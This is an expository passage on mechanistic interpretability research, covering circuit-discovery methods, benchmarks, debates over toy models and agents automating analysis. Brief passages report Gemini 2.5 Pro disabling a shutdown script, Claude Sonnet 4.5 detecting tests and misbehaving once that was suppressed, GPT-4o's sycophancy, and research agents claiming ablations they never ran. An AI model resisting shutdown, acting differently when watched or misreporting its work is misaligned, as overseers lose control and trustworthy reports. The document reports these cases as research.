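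The correct circuit in a compiled network is known exactly, so an extracted circuit can be checked against it. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two programs that Tracr had compiled into transformer weights. One reverses a list, and the other computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". When ACDC replaced activations with corrupted values, it scored 0.200 and 0.679. When it replaced them with zeros, it recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold.

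For indirect object identification, zeroing activations gave the worst result of the three settings, so a researcher who had tuned ACDC on compiled programs would have picked a poor setting for GPT-2. This is probably because an idle component in a compiled network writes zero, whereas later layers in a trained network have adapted to each component's usual output. Zeroing a component in a trained network therefore does damage even when it carries no information about the task. Compiled networks also lack the backup heads that make real circuits hard to separate.

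*InterpBench* (2024) contains 86 small transformers that researchers trained, rather than compiled, to carry out known programs along known circuits. On these models, ACDC performed substantially better than subnetwork probing, which learns which parts to keep by gradient descent. ACDC's performance did not differ significantly from that of EAP-IG, a version of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. Each model has only one algorithmic circuit, whereas a language model uses the same components for many tasks. The paper describes the benchmark as a worst-case test, since a method that fails on it has little chance on a large model. Passing it does not guarantee that a method will work on a large model.

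The MIB benchmark (Mueller and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on real language models. The full correct circuits in these models aren't known, so MIB rewards circuits that preserve the model's performance with few components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of EAP-IG has the best average result on MIB. In the paper's own experiments with Pythia models above 160 million parameters, however, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%. The paper suggests that choosing the top edges one by one can leave a set that doesn't connect. A method's rank on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work on a new task.

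### Two circuits in four neurons

Even a perfect search can't find the one true circuit if there are several. A made-up network with four neurons shows how this happens. It has to answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is 1:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

The output is $h_1 + h_2 + h_3 - 2h_4$, and the answer is "yes" if this is above 0.5.

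| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $h_4$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Six of the 16 possible subsets of neurons still answer every input correctly when we set the other neurons to zero. Two of these six have no neurons in common, and each fails on some input if we remove either of its neurons. The pair $h_1, h_2$ checks whether either input exceeds the other, while the pair $h_3, h_4$ adds the inputs and cancels the output when the total is two.

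Here, a search like ACDC's that deletes neurons instead of edges finds different circuits depending on the order in which it tests the neurons. The order 1, 2, 3, 4 leaves $h_3$ and $h_4$, while 3, 4, 1, 2 leaves $h_1$ and $h_2$. The order 4, 3, 2, 1 leaves $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_4$. By the end $h_4$ no longer helps, but the search kept it because the network still needed it when it was tested.

The same task can also yield different circuits in GPT-2. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC repeatedly on indirect object identification, changing only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. The circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them.

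In 2025, Méloux and colleagues trained small MLPs on Boolean functions and systematically tested whether each network had more than one valid explanation. The networks were small enough to list every candidate explanation. According to a summary by Bayat Makou and colleagues, a single network could have many circuits with zero error, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network's internal states. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network.

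### Two warnings from brackets

Matching brackets is a common test task because its rules are exact. After "( [ ]", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is ")". The obvious method is to look back to the most recent bracket that is still open, so one might expect a trained transformer to have an attention head that does this.

Wen and colleagues proved in 2023 that a transformer can solve a bracket-matching task even when the attention pattern in one layer is close to random. For example, the contributions of a matched pair of brackets can cancel, so that a head can attend to finished pairs without changing the answer. Networks that learned the task through ordinary training also had very different attention patterns from one another. A researcher who looked for an obvious bracket-matching pattern in a single layer could therefore wrongly conclude that a network hadn't learned the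 rule.

Friedman and colleagues, also in 2023, tested networks that they had simplified after training by reducing the number of dimensions in the internal vectors or grouping similar vectors together, as researchers often do to make a network readable. The simplified versions matched the originals well on the kind of data used in training, but less well on data that differed systematically, such as more deeply nested brackets. In some of these cases, the original network still gave the right answer when the simplified one didn't. A close match on familiar prompts is therefore weak evidence about what a network will do on unfamiliar ones, and most circuit studies report only matches on familiar prompts.

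### Same task, same parts?

If a circuit explains how a language model does a task, the same parts should matter from one prompt to the next, and they should matter more for that task than for others. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested both properties on six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They used EAP-IG to find the top 10% of components for each of 1,000 prompts per task, and defined the task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% for at least half the prompts. They repeated the analysis with individual MLP neurons.

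| Unit | Typical share of one prompt's circuit that is also in the task's circuit | Does removing a task's own circuit do more damage than removing another task's? |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | Barely: 0.7 percentage points of accuracy |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | Yes, far more |

Circuits made of whole components were thus consistent but not very specific to the task, partly because the components are so large. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so the top 10% is 23. In the Gemma models, over 90% of the circuit components were MLP layers, and Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP layers. Any two circuits made of 23 MLP layers would therefore share at least 20, whatever the tasks.

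The choice of method also affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. When Li and Subramani replaced EAP-IG with another attribution method, the two component circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit). EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

### When the prompt changes

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, question whether a task has a single mechanism at all. They first mixed two tasks in one dataset. One was addition, and the other, entity binding, asks questions such as which object is in box D. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for addition was useless for entity binding, and the reverse was nearly as bad. But a circuit from the mixed dataset did well on both:

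| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

A faithfulness score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it matches a model with no circuit. Almost all the edges in the mixed circuit came from one or both of the separate circuits. High faithfulness therefore can't show that a circuit contains only one mechanism.

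They then wrote variants of the same task, such as ones with more names or passive sentences, and tested whether a circuit from one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. The test was fairly strict, because any shortfall in faithfulness larger than sampling noise counted as a failure, but some shortfalls were large. In Qwen2.5 7B, the faithfulness of a circuit for recalling the first object in a list fell from 0.93 to 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

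Rai and colleagues interpret these failures as evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for different versions of a task. The seven pairs that failed in both directions support this best, because a pair could also fail in only one direction if the harder version uses all the steps of the easier one plus a few more.

### Different edges, same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues argue the opposite for a copying task, which induction heads perform. Each prompt contains five random tokens, a target, ten more random tokens, and the first five again, and the model has to predict the target. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by token frequency in the training data and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

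Judged by their edges, the circuits looked only slightly specialised. Circuits from the same band overlapped more than those from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable in all five models but tiny. In Pythia 1.4B, two circuits shared an average of 38.5% of their combined edges if they came from the same band and 36.6% if they came from different bands. Most of the variation between circuits therefore came from rerunning the search on a fresh sample of tokens.

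The edges that appeared in only one band's circuits also helped on other bands. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to a core of edges found in every condition, the gain in accuracy on other bands was 81–97% as large as on the band the edges came from. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy by themselves. Swapping internal activations between bands also suggested that the model uses those from different bands interchangeably.

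A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it could have detected one. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, in which one cue means "copy from the prompt" and another means "ignore the prompt and answer from memory". They confirmed by ablation that six of these transformers used different components for the two rules, and their method detected the difference in all six.

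They also found a flaw in the way many studies measure faithfulness. Suppose a head sends its output to 100 later components and the circuit includes only three of those edges. Many studies leave all 100 edges intact, because they ablate only components outside the circuit. This raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

The conflict with Rai and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because they also tested a copying task, and all nine pairs transferred in both directions. The pairs that failed in both directions came from indirect object identification and entity binding, where the versions differ in ways that could require different steps, such as the number of names or the position of an object. There is no obvious reason why an induction head would treat rare tokens differently. The copying result shows that a search can produce different circuits from one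 mechanism, but it doesn't show whether other tasks have one mechanism.

### Twenty circuits for one task

Chen and colleagues deliberately searched for different circuits for the same task. Their method learns which edges of GPT-2 to keep, sets everything else to zero, and penalizes reusing edges from earlier circuits. For indirect object identification, they found circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges that shared only 96. Both circuits scored the right name higher than the wrong one on every prompt. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model supports a task through many competing mechanisms, all active in normal use.

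Their own results give several reasons for doubt. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the overlap is small but twice what chance would give. More importantly, removing the smaller circuit from the model cut accuracy to 46%, even though nearly all of the other circuit's edges were still in place. In the four-neuron network, either pair works after we remove the other. The GPT-2 circuits aren't independent in that way. (The search also rewards circuits whose removal breaks the task, so this is partly by design.)

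The circuits from 20 runs with the penalty shared only 11 edges, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence against a shared core. But 20 random circuits of the same size would almost certainly share none, and these 11 edges alone were enough for the model to choose the right name over 90% of the time.

From those 11 edges, Chen and colleagues extracted a circuit of only three edges that was right 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input to the first MLP layer, then to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output. This head is one of the negative name movers, which lower the logit of whatever they attend to. In the three-edge circuit, its queries and keys receive no information about the prompt, so it should attend evenly to every token. If a prompt mentions John twice and Mary once, the head would then lower the logit of "John" more than that of "Mary", which leaves "Mary"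 ahead.

The circuit may get the right answer by counting names. In the full model, one of its heads attends mostly to Mary and pushes the output away from the right answer. The circuit's three edges exist in GPT-2, but GPT-2 probably doesn't solve the task the way they do in isolation.

Chen and colleagues argue that even these edges aren't essential. When they excluded all three, they found no circuit that did the whole task well, but they found good circuits for each order of the names separately. With a fixed order, however, the right answer is always the first name or always the second, so a circuit can succeed without detecting that a name repeats.

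A stricter target also made circuits more alike. With another search method, the least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 0.064 when the target was only to get the task right, and 0.340 when it was to match the full model's predictions over the whole vocabulary. Chen and colleagues suggest that the second target keeps edges unrelated to the task. That may be true, and the second target also rules out shortcuts that happen to put one name above another.

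They support their view with a proof that when a network adds up many small contributions, some subsets with few edges in common must produce nearly the same total, because there are so many possible subsets. The proof explains why a search can find many circuits, but it would hold whether the network ran one algorithm or several.

### Disjoint groups of neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examined a smaller kind of explanation, a group of neurons whose removal changes a model's answer. The AI company Goodfire had asked a language model a riddle about *The Lion King* with the answer "Scar". When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba" instead. Yavuz asked how many neurons in such a group are necessary. He used other models and groups of 12 neurons, which are small enough to test all 4,096 subsets.

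Each question had two steps, such as finding the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from a question about the first step alone, to see whether the model would answer "France" instead of "Paris". The answer changed in this way for 28 of 32 questions across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, while replacing the activations of random neurons never had this effect. The full group was rarely needed, and sometimes a single neuron was enough. For 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

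These alternatives were much more common when the gap between the two answers' logits was small. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a small gap and 4 of the 13 with a larger one, though Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data. The neurons' effects are nearly additive, which may explain the pattern. A group that pushes the answer more than twice as far as necessary can often be split into two parts that are each strong enough. Disjoint subsets may therefore belong to the same mechanism.

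The neuron groups still worked when Yavuz rephrased a question, but had much weaker effects on other questions. This is consistent with the broad transfer in the copying experiments, because these neurons carry information about particular subjects, while a copying circuit handles any token.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a group of neurons can pass the usual checks because the model needs its signal, even if that signal carries no information about the question. On a multiple-choice quiz about capital cities, zeroing 12 neurons reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 activations with those from other quiz questions changed nothing, because the neurons had nearly the same activations on every question.

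### Telling one algorithm from several

Different subgraphs can implement the same algorithm, so low edge overlap between circuits doesn't show that a network has several mechanisms. But claiming that the circuits are equivalent requires more evidence than equal accuracy, since the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms that both add numbers perfectly.

Unusual inputs can distinguish algorithms that agree on ordinary ones. The two pairs in the four-neuron network give the same answers for inputs of 0 and 1, but if both inputs are 0.5, the pair $h_1$ and $h_2$ gives 0, while the pair $h_3$ and $h_4$ gives 1. The three-edge circuit in GPT-2 allows a similar test. On most prompts that mention "Mary" a second time, the full model still ranks the right name higher. A circuit that only counts names should do much worse, because both names appear twice and the counts give little basis for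 choosing between them.

Researchers can also test whether a model uses the same algorithm for two versions of a prompt by patching an intermediate result from one version into the other. Suppose both versions require the model to work out which name repeats. If the algorithm is the same, patching in the activation that holds this result should produce the answer it implies. If the patch fails even though the same kind of patch works within each version, the model probably represents or uses the result differently in the two. The seven pairs of prompts whose circuits failed in both directions would be good cases to test. Researchers should patch the full model, because a pruned circuit may rely on a shortcut that the full model doesn't use.

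## The dispute over starting with small models

Researchers can rule out rival explanations much more easily in a small network than in a large one, but they disagree about whether studying small networks is a good use of their time. The dispute is over how much of what they learn from toy models helps with the most capable models, and what else they could be working on, though hardly anyone claims that toy models teach nothing.

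### What small models make possible

Researchers can often test a small network exhaustively. They can run the modular-addition network on every possible input, and Stander and colleagues trained more than 200 networks to check their account of how small networks combine permutations. No one can train a frontier language model 200 times to settle a disagreement about its algorithm. Some concepts from small models are also useful in much larger ones. Researchers now look for induction heads in models of every size, and the division into QK and OV circuits applies to any attention head.

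Liu defends toy models by comparing them with those in physics, where the term comes from. The Ising model of a magnet includes only the interactions between neighbouring atoms, yet it reproduces the loss of magnetism above a critical temperature.

Liu responds to the objection that findings from toy models don't transfer to large ones by building a path from the toy model to the real one, changing one feature of the network or the data at a time. If the two models behave differently, the behaviour must change somewhere along the path, and finding that point helps to explain the difference. The path can start from either end. In one project Liu supervised, the researchers couldn't make a simple dataset complicated enough to reproduce a large model's strange behaviour, but then noticed a setting that made the real data simpler.

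Zhong and colleagues followed a path like this between the Pizza and the Clock, examining the mechanism at each step. This is feasible with one-layer networks, but on a path from a small model to a large one, each step near the large end could require training and analysing another large model.

### A network with 432 parameters

Small networks aren't always easy to understand. ARC's *AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. One family reads a list of numbers and has to give the position of the second largest. For a list of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, ARC built a perfect solution by hand, with two neurons that end up holding

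$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

The logit for the first position is $h_1 - h_2$, and the logit for the second is $h_2 - h_1$. If the list is 3, 1, the neurons hold 0 and 2, so the logits are −2 and 2, and the network picks the second position. A trained network of the same size, with ten parameters, makes a mistake on about one in 13,000 lists. ARC calculated this rate from the weights without testing the network on any lists.

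ARC also more or less understands a network with 32 parameters, but not one with 432. The larger network handles lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out roughly what five of its 16 neurons do, such as keeping track of the largest number so far. Most of the other neurons have denser connections.

ARC's standard is much stricter than that of most circuit studies. An explanation must predict the network's accuracy from its weights at least as well as random testing does with the same amount of computation. The failure therefore doesn't mean that ordinary methods reveal nothing about such networks. ARC concludes that the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complicated models, since anyone who hopes to explain billions of parameters should first be able to explain a few hundred easily. Someone who doubts that full understanding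 is possible could cite the same result.

### Are toy problems easier in kind?

Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, argued in 2023 that toy problems are fundamentally easier to solve than real ones. In his view, explaining a network mechanistically requires something like program synthesis, which means automatically writing programs that do a given job. He compared solving toy problems by hand to having people write simple algorithms for search or modular addition and calling this part of a program-synthesis agenda. He also thought the work should eventually lead to competitive engineering, and saw no clear trend towards this after six years of circuits research.

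One reply was that toy problems in science have often led to theories that helped with real problems, and that understanding small mechanisms can be useful in unpredictable ways. Casper found this plausible but vague, and he doubted that the benefits would extend to safety in particular.

Induction heads partly counter Casper's argument, since researchers worked out the mechanism by hand and can now scan for it automatically. His comparison applies better to explaining an unfamiliar circuit, which researchers still mostly do by hand.

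Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, also credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better state space models, an alternative to transformers, and names H3 and BASED as examples. These are improvements in model design, and Potts admits that he has no comparable success story for safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, neither step involved analysing the model's circuits. Potts wants researchers to analyse problems that matter instead of choosing only toy problems that show off a method.

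### Checking the real model

Nanda recommended toy models but complained that some people wrote detailed research proposals with no step for checking whether real language models do the same thing as the toy models. He called this a crucial mistake.

An explanation of a real model may still be incomplete if researchers study the model on only one narrow task. Because language models use superposition, a wider range of prompts may activate features and circuits that overlap with the one under study and that the narrow prompts never revealed. A toy model trained only on that task has few other mechanisms, so an explanation that covers all its training data is more likely to be true of the whole network. Some researchers might therefore prefer the toy model, though they would still have to find out how much it has in common with a larger one.

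Casper raised a related doubt about subnetworks. In 2020, Ramanujan and colleagues showed that one can "train" a random network just by deleting the weights that harm its performance. So a subnetwork that does a task by itself doesn't necessarily do that task inside the full network, even in GPT-2.

### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why Nanda's team there had given up complete reverse-engineering as its guiding goal. Features spread across layers, and networks compensate when researchers remove parts of them. There is no sign that the errors left by sparse autoencoders will go away, or that models designed to be readable will become efficient enough for frontier use.

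The team now chooses problems that it thinks matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. It measures progress with proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that stand in for goals no one can test yet.

Its main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it was unusually good at recognising tests. Researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other ordinary use, and subtracted it as the model ran. Sonnet then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, which didn't require knowing how the model recognises a test. The subtraction may also have changed concepts related to misbehaviour, which would confound the result. The DeepMind team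 doesn't think this happened but considers it important to check.

Proxy tasks also changed the team's view of its own work. The team had expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoders to generalize better to unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but they mostly didn't. Autoencoders were more useful when researchers didn't know what to look for, such as when they had to discover a goal hidden in a model.

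Researchers could solve some problems without looking inside the network. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

The Google DeepMind team still works with activations and explores out of curiosity, but it aims to check after about two weeks whether this has led to anything testable. A correct prediction about an intervention can be enough. The team doesn't count toy models or GPT-2 Small among its "robustly useful" settings, because they are so far from frontier models that researchers may end up studying their quirks. It says projects that use them can still be great but have to meet a higher standard.

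In 2022–23, Nanda advised researchers to simplify the model until they could understand it. His team now recommends keeping the capable model and trying simple methods first, such as prompts, probes and steering. Researchers must still verify their findings, but the findings now also have to be useful. The advice changed partly because models did, since hardly anyone had observed models recognising tests before 2025. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after publishing the team's new approach, Nanda said that pursuing near-complete understanding had been useless for the Sonnet problem.

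These cases are good evidence that partial understanding is enough for some important problems. They are weaker evidence against starting with toy models, because none of them compares a team that did so with one that didn't.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, the first author of the study of weight-sparse transformers, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he describes as his personal opinion and not OpenAI's. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, where each experiment gives a little information and may mislead. With a proper debugger, a programmer notices several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects AGI to be very different from current models, so a fix that no one understands could stop working without warning.

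Weight-sparse training can't scale to frontier models, but Gao thinks a readable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, could reveal recurring motifs that researchers could use to build a readable GPT-2. This would apply the toy-model-first strategy to successively larger models.

Gao denies that such work lacks feedback. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests he knows of, so he argues that researchers can measure progress by passing increasingly strict tests. The DeepMind team's experience suggests a weakness in this plan. In early 2024 the team improved the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders but learned little about what the autoencoders were good for.

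One commenter told Gao that full understanding is unattainable because AI systems inherit so much of the world's detail. Being certain of any answer about a model would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere invalidates it, and backup and negative heads make even a good approximate argument difficult. Another commenter defended Gao, arguing that pragmatic methods are limited. Optimising a model against a warning signal encourages it to hide whatever triggers the signal, whereas a deeper understanding might let developers fix the cause.

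In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, Richard Ngo objected to asking researchers for a path to impact in advance. He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and he thought the requirement would steer people away from important discoveries. Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but expects too many to do so anyway because they enjoy it.

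Other critics think the pragmatic approach has the drawbacks of both alternatives. Studying a model's internals takes more effort than prompting it, but under this approach the work has to beat prompting on a chosen task. A project could teach researchers something real about a model and still be dropped because it lost that comparison. This is less of a problem if a successful prediction counts as a proxy task, as the DeepMind team says it can.

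### Facts and priorities

Evidence could settle some of these disagreements. Researchers can check whether a mechanism found in a small model recurs in a large one, though the answer varies by mechanism. They can also try to make a model the size of GPT-1 readable, or to explain ARC's 432-parameter network to ARC's standard. To test whether toy models teach useful skills, they could give two teams the same problem in a large model and the same total time, and let only one team spend part of that time studying a small version first.

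Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. The DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five years. People have more reason to support slow research if they expect more time, or if they expect future systems to differ greatly from current ones. On the second point, the team replies that it is hard to guess which findings would carry over to those systems.

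The dispute is also mostly about what the next researcher should work on. Google DeepMind calls reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't want it to stop. It also admits it can't easily tell how many people work on reverse-engineering, which makes it harder to judge whether the field needs more or fewer.

### If agents do the analysis

All these judgements depend on how much effort the work takes, and interpreting circuits by hand is slow even in models trained to be readable. AI agents that design experiments, write the code and revise their hypotheses could greatly reduce that effort.

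Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested an agent on 84 circuits from the InterpBench benchmark. The agent knew which components belonged to each circuit and had to work out what they did. The researchers ran it with four language models:

| Measure | Best result | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Right label for a component, out of five | 79% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
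| Quality of a component's description, from 0 to 1 | 0.59 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Right description of the whole task | 83% | Gemini 3.1 Pro |

The first result is less impressive than it looks, because the circuits averaged only about two components each and one label applied to 44% of all components. The stronger models usually formed sensible hypotheses but often failed to test them properly. When the agent used GPT-5.4, only 52% of its attempts to run code finished without an error. On a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama 3 8B, the agent using Claude correctly explained 8 of 10 components.

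Published circuits are a less reliable test. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 repeat six analyses by human researchers, and it appeared competitive with them. But the model seemed to have memorized at least one of the analyses in training and could guess others from superficial cues. Letting it design its own experiments gave no consistent advantage over giving it a fixed set of results. Some of the human answers were doubtful too. Earlier researchers had labelled one attention head in Pythia 160M a previous-token head, but it gave the previous token its highest attention score in only 42% of cases.

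Agents are also starting to choose what to explain. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* (2026) describes a system that searches for features in Gemma 2 models and weight-sparse transformers and explains them.

In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) argues that the bottleneck has moved from running experiments to reviewing what agents report. Some agents claimed to have done ablations when their code showed they had not. *MechEvalAgent*, which describes a system for checking such work, reports that research agents often sound competent without knowing what steps a solid analysis requires. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) therefore proposes evaluating research by running its code as well as reading the paper.

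Easier analysis would help Gao's programme most, since it requires far more circuit work than the pragmatic one. But an agent's mistakes about a frontier model are hard to catch when no one knows the right answer. Khan and colleagues could score their agent on 163 components because each belonged to a small network with a known program. Small models could therefore become more valuable for testing agents, even if their mechanisms turn out to reveal little about large ones.
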